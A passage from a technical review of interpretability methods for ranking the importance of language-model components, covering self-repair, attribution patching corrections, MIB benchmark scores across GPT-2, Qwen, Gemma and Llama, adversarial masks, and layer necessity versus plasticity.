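The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit among the components instead. It is the average amount a component adds to the score when components are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. A adds 1 if it is added before B and nothing if it is added after, so its average is 0.5. B also gets 0.5, and C gets 0.3. These values sum to the intact model's score, but computing them exactly requires the score of every subset of components.

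| Component | Single ablation | Sparse mask, first run | Sparse mask, second run | Shapley value | Restored alone to a fully ablated model | Single ablation in a model without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | kept | removed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | removed | kept | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| C | 0.3 | kept | kept | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column matters most for comparing models. Component A ranks first in the model without a backup and joint last in the model with one, though it does the same thing in both. A backup in one model is therefore enough to make two models' single-ablation rankings differ.

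The set tests give conflicting results here too. A and C alone score the full 1.3, so they pass the sufficiency test. But ablating them leaves B in place, and the model still scores 1.0. Running only one of the two tests would mislead a researcher.

Restoring components to an ablated model, instead of removing them from an intact one, reveals both A and B. But two components that work only as a pair would each score 0 when restored alone. Shapley values can't distinguish whether B always works alongside A or starts only when A is removed. B gets 0.5 either way, because each subset's score is the same in both cases.

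Learning all the scores jointly can help. *S^3martCirc* (2026) compares a learned mask with a gradient-based method that scores each component separately. On indirect object identification (IOI) in a Llama model, ablating the mask's 35 components reduced accuracy by 69%, while ablating the other method's circuit, about 48 components on average, reduced it by only 5.67%. The paper attributes this difference to interactions that separate scoring misses. But joint learning can't be the whole explanation, since two other masking methods did much worse. The mask is also optimized for the largest possible accuracy drop, which is what this test measures.

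### Self-repair in real models

Language models contain many cases like A and B. When other components make up for part of what an ablation removes, researchers call this self-repair.

The best-studied case is IOI in GPT-2 small, where three heads do most of the copying of the correct name and eight known backup heads can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) sets aside the three main heads, ranks the other 141 and uses AUC to measure how well the ranking picks out the backups. AUC is the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking the heads by their ablation effects in the intact model gives an AUC of 0.60, while ranking them by how much those effects grow once the main heads are ablated gives 0.94.

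Backups account for only part of the repair. The heads that oppose the right name also suppress it less when the main heads are removed. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these opposing heads suppress the name less because they attend less to it, while the backups attend more to it and copy it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition already exists in the intact model. On IOI, the paper derives a rule for how strongly a head should respond to an intervention of a given size, and all seven heads that follow the rule are opposing heads of this kind. If that is right, some apparent repair is only a weakening of existing opposition.

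Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and could otherwise have explained the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head adds 1.0 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.4, the rest of the model has repaired 0.6. The model partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers.

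Part of the repair comes from the network's arithmetic, not from a backup component. The normalisation step rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a similar effect inside attention. A head computes a score for each position, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Ablating the first score moves its weight to the second position, which leaves the output at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both scores are ablated.

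Gradients miss these scores as well. If s is a position's attention weight and g is how strongly the model's output depends on that weight, the slope for the score at position j is

slope = s(j) × sum over other positions k of s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

In the example, g is 1 at the first two positions, so their difference is 0, and the third position has no weight. The slope is therefore exactly 0, even though the first two positions together determine the output.

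Masking the head's own output avoids this problem, because the mask acts after the softmax. The problem instead lowers the scores of earlier components that feed the head's queries and keys. Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights and found them in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Self-repair may therefore lower the scores of early components more in one model than in another.

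Edin and colleagues correct for this by flattening the softmax when they compute gradients, which approximates ablating several scores together. They add that if an intervention would change only one of the scores, the right causal quantity is that score's individual effect rather than the joint effect.

### Estimating the effects instead of measuring them

Exact patching requires at least one run of the model per component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

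estimated effect = (patched value − original value) · slope of the task measure

One backward pass gives every slope, as with Michel and colleagues' pruning score. The estimate is exact only if the measure changes linearly between the original value and the patched one.

In an early test, Syed, Rager and Conmy (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the edges of a small model that completes Python docstrings. The fit was poor, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be perfect). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Averaged over three tasks, the estimates still recovered circuits from earlier studies better than ACDC, which uses exact patching. Rough estimates may separate the important edges from the rest but rank the important ones in the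 wrong order.

The errors also differ by component type. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on IOI in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the formula but changes how the slope passes backward through the network, for instance by treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. RelP raised the correlation for those MLP outputs to 0.956, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller. A ranking that mixes heads and MLP blocks can therefore misplace one type relative to the other even if the order within each type is right.

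Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error to its source. If δ is the change in the component's value and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes, then

exact effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Earlier corrections used the curvature at the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature was worse than not correcting. The downstream curvature term takes one more backward pass to compute and is added to the original estimate, so an estimate of 1.0 and a term of −0.6 give a corrected effect of 0.4.

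The size of the second term relative to the estimate, 0.6 in this example, can also help identify inaccurate estimates. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were off by that much.

When the patch changes a component's value a lot, one correction is not enough, so Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives their average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, before correction and after correction in five steps. The errors are percentages of the range of exact effects.

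| Model | IOI, uncorrected | IOI, corrected | Factual recall, uncorrected | Factual recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 18.0 | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 2.9 | 41.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 6.6 | 51.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 3.5 | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 60.8 | 56.9 |

On IOI, the uncorrected errors are similar in all five models. The correction removes most of the error in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama, but little in Pythia-410M, where a single-step correction raises it to 47.5%. On factual recall, the errors are large in every model and mostly remain after correction. This may be partly because these prompts replace a word with a random token, a cruder change than swapping two names.

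Errors of this size can change a component's rank. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated names, ranks 7th for IOI by exact patching. Attribution patching understates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The head's warning ratio is 1.32, well above the threshold, and correcting the estimate moves the head up to 12th.

Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of patching each component separately, so A and B would still score 0 in the three-component example.

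### The same tests in five models

Li and Subramani applied these tests to Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They ranked components with RelP and with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the slope at five points between the two prompts. Neither method learns a mask, but the tests would work the same way for one that does.

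For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit, C(i). The task's circuit, S, contains every component that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then calculated

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C(i)| / |C(i)|

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with S ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Reuse is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the common set, S. The control is a random set from outside S with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. If the intact model gets 100% of answers right, but gets 80% right without the control set and 20% right without S, necessity is 0.6.

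Median reuse was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. Reuse would be close to 0 if the prompt circuits were random, because hardly any component would appear in half of them. The rankings are therefore fairly stable from prompt to prompt. However, the result depends on the cutoff of one half. When a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit, mean reuse under EAP-IG was 38.5%.

The table gives the other results by model. The MLP shares are averages over the six tasks.

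| Model | Components | MLP share of all components | MLP share of circuits, EAP-IG | MLP share of circuits, RelP | Necessity, EAP-IG | Necessity, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 234 | 11% | 93.5% | 43% | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 234 | 11% | 98.5% | 42% | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 700 | 4% | 34% | 37% | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 700 | 4% | 37% | 41% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
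| Qwen3-4B | 1,188 | 3% | 33% | 30% | 0.69 | 0.08 |

Under EAP-IG, the Gemma circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, which makes them look like a different kind of mechanism. Most of this difference comes from the size of the circuit relative to the number of MLP blocks. EAP-IG ranks most MLP blocks near the top in all five models, but each circuit contains only a tenth of the model's components. For Gemma, that is about 24 components, and the model has 26 MLP blocks, so they can fill the whole circuit. For Llama, it is 70 components, but the model has only 28 MLP blocks, so they can fill at most 40% of a prompt's circuit. Under RelP, the difference between the families nearly disappears.

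The published circuit sizes also undermine the control. They imply that every EAP-IG circuit in the table contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, which leaves too few outside the circuit for a control with the same number. The necessity test therefore compares removing most of the MLP blocks with removing fewer of them, which probably inflates the EAP-IG values. RelP circuits in Gemma 2 2B are small enough for a matched control, and their necessity is only 0.11.

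#### Important for this task, or for any task?

A component can be necessary for a task because every task needs it. To check for this, Li and Subramani ablated each task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The gap averaged 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG. For example, ablating the Boolean logic circuit hurt addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit did. Under RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 points under EAP-IG and 6.9 under RelP.

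The circuits overlap heavily, which explains the small gap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task was. Even components that belonged to only one task's circuit were rarely specific to that task. Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

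Individual MLP neurons showed the reverse pattern. Their specificity gap under EAP-IG was 29.4 points, but median reuse was only 3.9%, so different prompts of the same task mostly drew on different neurons. When heads and MLP blocks are ranked together, two models may agree on the top of the ranking simply because both depend on their MLP blocks for every task. Ranking heads and MLP blocks separately would at least reveal this.

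#### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to estimate the effects of patching, but they agreed only weakly. The mean Spearman correlation between their scores for the same prompt was 0.36. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 across tasks in the Llama models and from 0.13 to 0.42 in the Gemma models. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The overlap between methods was still well above the 0.05 or so expected for random sets of a tenth of the components.

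Some of this disagreement may come from how the methods were set up. Li and Subramani computed RelP slopes on the altered prompt, which corresponds to restoring components to a damaged run, while EAP-IG averages over points between the two prompts. As the redundancy example shows, restoring and removing components can give different rankings even when both measurements are exact.

### Masks that pass the sufficiency test too easily

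A circuit can reproduce the model's answers without working the way the model does. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests how often faithfulness leads researchers to the wrong circuit. The study ran each discovery method 30 times per task and compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. The circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out tests in 13.2% of pairs from a method that learns edge masks and in 24.4% of pairs from EAP-IG. In these pairs, choosing by faithfulness would have discarded the better circuit.

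One reason is that the sufficiency test tries only one setting, in which everything outside the circuit is fully ablated. Suppose component D adds 1 to the right answer's score and component E subtracts 1. Ablating both changes nothing, so a sparse mask removes both, although ablating either one alone would change the output. The heads in GPT-2 small that oppose the right name could cause such cancellation.

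Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They let each part outside the circuit be off, on or anywhere in between, and search for the combination that does the most damage. If these parts are irrelevant, no combination should change the output. The masks this search finds are called adversarial masks.

The test used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It divided the model into about 10,000 simple pieces of the weight matrices, rather than into heads or MLP blocks, and many of these parts span several heads. Given "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. An ordinary sparse mask kept six parts and raised the probability to 0.895. Those six parts suggested a simple explanation, with one path carrying the gender of "princess" and another responding to the verb. Under adversarial masks,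 however, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the mask against both random and adversarial settings, it kept 150 parts, and the probability under adversarial masks was 0.443. A mask trained against random settings alone kept 14 parts, and the probability again fell below 0.0005. They conclude that the six parts are sufficient for the answer but leave out most of the computation, including whatever suppresses competing predictions. This would also explain how six parts could outperform the full model.

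The jump from 6 to 150 overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the penalty on open masks was also about eleven times weaker in the second case. The collapse of the six-part circuit does not depend on that comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most masking methods without adversarial training to have the same problem, but they did not test masks on whole heads and MLP blocks.

Adversarial masks don't give a definite count of the parts a computation uses either, because the result depends on the strength of the search. For Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of the whole model, the divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. A strong enough search can combine tiny effects from parts that do almost nothing in normal use, so requiring complete robustness would make nearly every part count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues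 instead suggest that a circuit should withstand the ablations researchers would realistically perform, on the inputs they care about.

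## Whether a method stays accurate from one model to the next

To compare a ranking method's accuracy across models, researchers have to run it on the same tasks in each model and score the results the same way. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, does this for four open-weight models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### What the benchmark measures

The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

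Mueller and colleagues did not test every model on every task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of the colour questions, and there is little point in looking for the mechanism of a task that a model can't do. Qwen and Gemma break numbers into single digits, so they excluded both from the arithmetic tasks. IOI has results for all four models, the colour questions for three, the easy science questions for Gemma and Llama, and everything else for Llama alone. Of these twelve combinations of model and task, six are in Llama. The four models come from different families, so no two differ only in size.

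For each combination, the method scores every edge or component. The benchmark builds ten circuits from the top of the ranking, keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and patches everything outside each circuit with the values from a matched prompt. Each circuit gets a faithfulness score, f(k), where k is the share of edges it keeps. As before, 0 matches the fully ablated model and 1 matches the full model.

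Two measures summarise the curve of f(k) against k. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under f(k), and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between f(k) and 1, and 0 is best. Suppose a method's circuits have these values at five sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
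| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The area over each interval is its width times the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.07

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25

The CPR is close to 1 only because the small circuits are too weak, the large ones are too strong, and these errors offset each other. CMD counts both.

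A method scores well on CPR if it finds the components that help the right answer, and on CMD if it finds every component with a strong effect, including those that oppose the right answer. Researchers therefore rank components by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the same method can produce different circuits for the two measures.

Even a useless ranking has a CPR above zero. If every circuit with up to half the edges has a faithfulness of 0, and faithfulness then climbs to 1 for the full model, CPR is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. Random rankings in the benchmark score close to this, with a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75.

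### Rankings of edges

The table gives CMD for several methods on the two tasks that have results for at least three models. The methods score edges by counterfactual patching or an estimate of it, with two exceptions. One row uses mean ablation, and information flow routes makes no intervention, instead scoring an edge by how similar one component's output is to the next component's input.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Llama, IOI | Qwen, colours | Gemma, colours | Llama, colours |
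|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.20 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| The same, with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
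| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Exact patching has the best score in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen, on the same task, its score is closer to that of a random ranking than to those of the other patching methods. This is surprising because attribution patching and EAP-IG only estimate what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge, so they used fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. They add that the second reason can't fully explain the result, since the mask method considers many edges together and isn't the best performer either.

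They also trained a model to do IOI through a circuit they had fixed in advance, so they knew which edges belonged to it. Exact patching ranked a circuit edge above a non-circuit edge with probability 0.28, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The learned masks did so with probability 0.74.

The mask method in the table, uniform gradient sampling, does equally well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen. On Qwen's colour questions it scores 0.20, and Edin and colleagues list a CPR of 1.17 for the same case. If both scores describe the same circuits, the areas above and below 1 add up to 0.20 and differ by 0.17, so about 0.185 of the error comes from circuits exaggerating the behaviour (above 1) and only 0.015 from circuits falling short of it (below 1).

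The masks' accuracy in the two larger models is unknown because the method needed too much memory to run on them. Exact patching, which patches every edge one by one, was too slow. The most direct tests of edge rankings therefore cover only models with up to half a billion parameters.

EAP-IG is the most consistent of the methods tested on all four models. Its CMD on IOI stays between 0.01 and 0.04, so it works about equally well in each model on that task. It does worse on science questions in Llama, where its CMD is 0.11 on the easy set and 0.22 on the hard set.

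The effect of a weaker method could easily be mistaken for a difference between models, as two rows show. With mean ablation, attribution patching seems far more accurate in Llama (0.04) than in GPT-2 small (0.29), but the gap nearly disappears with counterfactual patching. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual patching to do better because the benchmark tests circuits that way, but using mean ablation instead lowers accuracy much more in GPT-2 small than in Llama. Information flow routes get worse on IOI with each larger model, and they do worse than random in Gemma and Llama.

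Edin and colleagues' full method combines their correction for self-repair inside attention with two others. One treats the normalisation factor as a constant, and the other halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. With all three corrections, the method found edge circuits with a higher CPR than EAP-IG's for every model and task Edin and colleagues tested. On IOI, the gain was 11% in Gemma and 21% to 24% in the other three models. They did not test the corrections separately on circuits, so these gains don't show how much self-repair inside attention distorts the rankings in each model.

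### Rankings of whole components

Mueller and colleagues found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks score poorly, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing edges. How much this lowers the score depends on the model. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so it can't fit into any circuit with 1% of the edges or fewer. A first-layer head in Llama has about 3,000, but that is only 0.19% of the total, so it fits into a circuit with 0.2% of the edges.

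Arora and colleagues later tuned and re-ran many methods on whole components. The table gives their CPR results on the validation set. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two prompts, as EAP-IG does for edges.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Llama, IOI | Qwen, colours | Gemma, colours | Llama, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
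| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 1.29 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 0.95 |
| Node Pruning | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Masks with an L1 penalty | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| Matryoshka | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.81 | 2.22 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.69 |

The first row matters most here because exact patching of one component at a time produces the causal ranking that researchers would like to check mask scores against. On IOI, the circuits built from that ranking get steadily worse from GPT-2 small to Llama, where they score 0.42, not far above a random ranking. Size alone doesn't explain this, because exact patching scores between 1.14 and 1.36 on Llama's five other tasks.

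The measured effects still correctly describe what happens when a single component changes. But in Llama they are much less informative about which components can perform IOI together. Masks with an L1 penalty score 2.06 there. If a mask ranking disagrees with the single-component effects in this case, that is little reason to distrust the masks. Redundancy is a plausible cause, but these scores can't confirm it.

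The second and third rows show the effect of changing the number of points used in integrated gradients. With five points, the method works reasonably well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Gemma but no better than chance in Qwen. With ten points, Qwen's score rises from 0.25 to 1.37 and Llama's from 0.39 to 1.52. A researcher who chose five points based on GPT-2 small would have concluded that the method fails in Qwen. Qwen's five-point score of 0.25 is what a ranking gets if no circuit works until it includes nearly every component. Putting one indispensable component at the bottom of the ranking would be enough to cause this.

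Whether Node Pruning or ten-point integrated gradients produces better circuits also depends on the model, even when the task is the same. On the colour questions, Node Pruning does better in Qwen and Llama but worse in Gemma. On the easy science questions, it does better in Llama (1.58 versus 1.08) and worse in Gemma (1.43 versus 1.50).

### Matryoshka attribution's lead

The Matryoshka method has the best CPR in every column of the table, and its lead is larger on edges. Arora and colleagues report that it averages 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led in every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%.

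The validation scores suggest that much of this wide range depends on the model. In Gemma, the Matryoshka method's edge circuits have a CPR 1.6 to 1.7 times that of EAP-IG on all three tasks. In the other models, the ratio is between 2.5 and 7.5.

Part of Gemma's shortfall comes from how the scores are trained. Arora and colleagues tried a variant with hard masks, which are exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs, while the soft masks still supply the gradient. This raised the CPR of Gemma's edge circuits from 2.67 to 4.02 on the colour questions and from 2.53 to 4.22 on the easy science questions. No other combination of model and task changed by more than about 6%. Settings that look harmless on average can also produce a poor ranking in one model. In whole-component circuits, the method with hard masks and logarithmic sampling of circuit sizes scored 1.82 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 2.26 in Llama,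 but 0.25 in Qwen.

Training time is another such setting. Training for ten times as many steps barely changed the whole-component scores in the three smaller models. On the easy science questions, Gemma's score rose only from 2.14 to 2.23, while Llama's rose from 2.20 to 3.35. The standard 500 steps seem to be enough for a few hundred components but too few for a thousand, at least on Llama's harder tasks. Llama's scores on those tasks are also noisier. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation of CPR was 0.43 for Llama on the hard science questions, compared with less than 0.03 for every model on IOI.

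A ranking can have a high CPR even when the small circuits at its top are poor, so Arora and colleagues also report compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the right answer above the matched prompt's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Compactness can't exceed 1, and small circuits count for much more in it than in CPR. The standard Matryoshka edge circuits score lower on compactness than those of EAP-IG in ten of the twelve combinations. In GPT-2 small on IOI, for example, the Matryoshka circuits have a CPR of 10.59, compared with 2.02 for EAP-IG, but a compactness of 0.74, compared with 0.90.

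Sampling circuit sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale fixes most of this and lowers CPR only slightly. With this change, the method matches or beats EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and Qwen, and is at most 0.01 behind it in Llama. In Gemma it still trails EAP-IG on every task, by 0.02 on IOI and by 0.14 and 0.17 on the other two.

#### Where the methods disagree

Arora and colleagues compared the methods' component rankings by Spearman correlation. The Matryoshka ranking differs from those of the weaker gradient methods on MLP blocks, but hardly on attention heads. It is similar to the rankings from the stronger methods, including exact patching and the two mask methods. This fits the earlier finding that plain attribution patching estimates the effects of MLP outputs especially badly. Two rankings can therefore match well on heads, which make up most of the components, and still lead to very different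 circuits.

These correlations are averages over the benchmark's tasks, so they can't show whether the methods agree better in one model than in another. For GPT-2 small, the methods' scores can be compared with the published IOI circuit. The methods largely agree about its key components, except for the MLP scores of plain attribution patching and the scores of head 6 in layer 9. This head belongs to the published circuit, and the Matryoshka method and the mask methods score it highly, but exact patching and integrated gradients put it among the lowest. A method can therefore rank an important head too low even in the model that researchers know best, and even when its circuits score well overall.

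### Which comparisons the scores allow

Differences in CPR along a row of these tables usually don't show that a method is more accurate in one model than in another.

The first problem is that the denominator of faithfulness, the gap in logit difference between the full model and the fully patched one, varies between models. Suppose circuits in two models each have a logit difference of 6, and patching everything gives 0 in both models. If the full models have logit differences of 3 and 1, faithfulness is 2 for the first circuit and 6 for the second. The circuits perform equally well, but the second scores three times as high because its full model has a smaller logit difference.

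The second problem is that CPR has no upper limit. The Matryoshka method's 10.59 on IOI in GPT-2 small means that its circuits, on average over their sizes, favour the right name more than ten times as strongly as the full model does. Circuits can exceed the full model by leaving out edges that oppose the right name. The possible gain depends on the model, and GPT-2 small is known for strong opposing heads. Scores far above 1 therefore reflect both the quality of the ranking and the amount of opposition in the model. As Arora and colleagues point out, such scores can also cancel out failures at other circuit sizes, and large circuits dominate the total. In the worked example above, circuits with at least half of the edges contribute 0.60 of the total of 1.07.

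Errors don't cancel in CMD, and a perfect method would score 0 in any model, but CMD still measures errors in units of the model's own logit difference. Comparing models by their averages over tasks is no safer with either measure, because the averages cover different tasks. GPT-2 small's average is its IOI score alone, while Llama's covers six tasks, some much harder.

It is safer to rank methods within one model and task, then check whether the order holds elsewhere. The methods' scores share a denominator there, so the model's own scale does not affect the order. By this standard, accuracy does not carry over reliably between models. On IOI, exact edge patching beats EAP-IG in GPT-2 small but does much worse than it in Qwen. Node Pruning and integrated gradients swap order between Gemma and Llama. The Matryoshka method is the main exception, but its lead is in CPR, which is close to what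 its training maximises.

### When two measures of importance part ways

All four benchmark models are transformers. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of designs, but studies whole layers. State-space models, such as Mamba, read text by updating a running state and do not attend back to earlier tokens. The study tests whether two common ways of ranking layers agree, and whether their agreement depends on the model's design.

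Necessity is the rise in loss when the model skips a layer, which makes it the layer-level version of a single-component effect. Plasticity is how much a layer's weights change when the model learns a new task:

necessity of layer i = loss with layer i skipped − loss of the intact model

plasticity of layer i = ‖change in the weights of layer i‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Abbes and colleagues obtained the change by fine-tuning each model with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two layer rankings for each task and averaged the correlations over tasks.

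In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters, there was a negative correlation between a layer's necessity (how much the model suffers without it) and its plasticity (how much it changes in training). The most necessary layers were early, and the most plastic were late. The correlation was generally positive in the Mamba models, although it was −0.02 in Falcon-Mamba-7B, and it reached 0.54 in RWKV, another recurrent design. It was close to zero in the two largest transformers, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so it depends on size as well as design. Abbes and colleagues attribute this to plasticity spreading to some early layers in the largest models, while necessity stays concentrated in early layers.

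Neither the first layer nor the use of LoRA accounts for the negative correlation. The first layer is unusually important in transformers, but leaving it out only weakened the correlation. Fine-tuning all the weights of 13 models without LoRA produced changes with a similar profile and did not reverse the pattern.

These results don't show that necessity is a less accurate measure in one design than in another. Necessity and plasticity are different properties, and in transformers they are highest at opposite ends of the network. Problems arise when a researcher estimates one of them with a score that takes less compute. In transformers, gradient-based scores tend to agree with necessity, while the size of a layer's activations tends to agree with plasticity. In Mamba, where necessity and plasticity overlap, both kinds of score look much the same. A score that passes a check in Mamba could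 therefore measure the wrong property in a transformer.

Abbes and colleagues trained models on one task and then on a second, updating only six layers each time. In transformers, updating the six most plastic layers caused more forgetting of the first task than updating the six least plastic ones (p < 0.001). In state-space models, there was no significant difference (p = 0.45). Whether training the top-ranked or bottom-ranked layers led to better performance on multiple-choice questions depended on both the scoring method and the model family.

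One model, Zamba2-2.7B, combines both designs, with 45 Mamba blocks and 9 attention blocks. The attention blocks, a sixth of the layers, received 36% of the weight change but accounted for only 10% of the total necessity. The overall correlation between necessity and plasticity is only 0.05 because it averages over two kinds of block that behave differently.

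## How much a ranking moves when architecture and size stay fixed

Two models' importance rankings may disagree because the models differ or because the rankings are noisy. To tell which, researchers need to know how well two rankings of the same model agree. Suppose a researcher runs a masking method twice on one model and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.6. If another model had the same true order and equally noisy rankings, comparing one run from each model would also give a correlation of about 0.6. That is the highest correlation to expect between the two models, so a result of 0.6 would be no evidence that they differ. Researchers can correct the correlation for noise, but they have to measure the noise first.

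### Refitting the masks on one model

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates of their causal head gating method ten times, with different random seeds, for each of four Llama 3 models and three tasks. The table gives the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Runs | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | all ten | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
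| Syntax | at least one | 72.1% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| Commonsense | all ten | 3.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| Commonsense | at least one | 56.6% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | all ten | 38.3% | 24.6% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| Mathematics | at least one | 81.1% | 75.1% | 74.4% | 75.0% |

On syntax, about 70% of heads helped in at least one run, but only about 1% helped in every run, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics.

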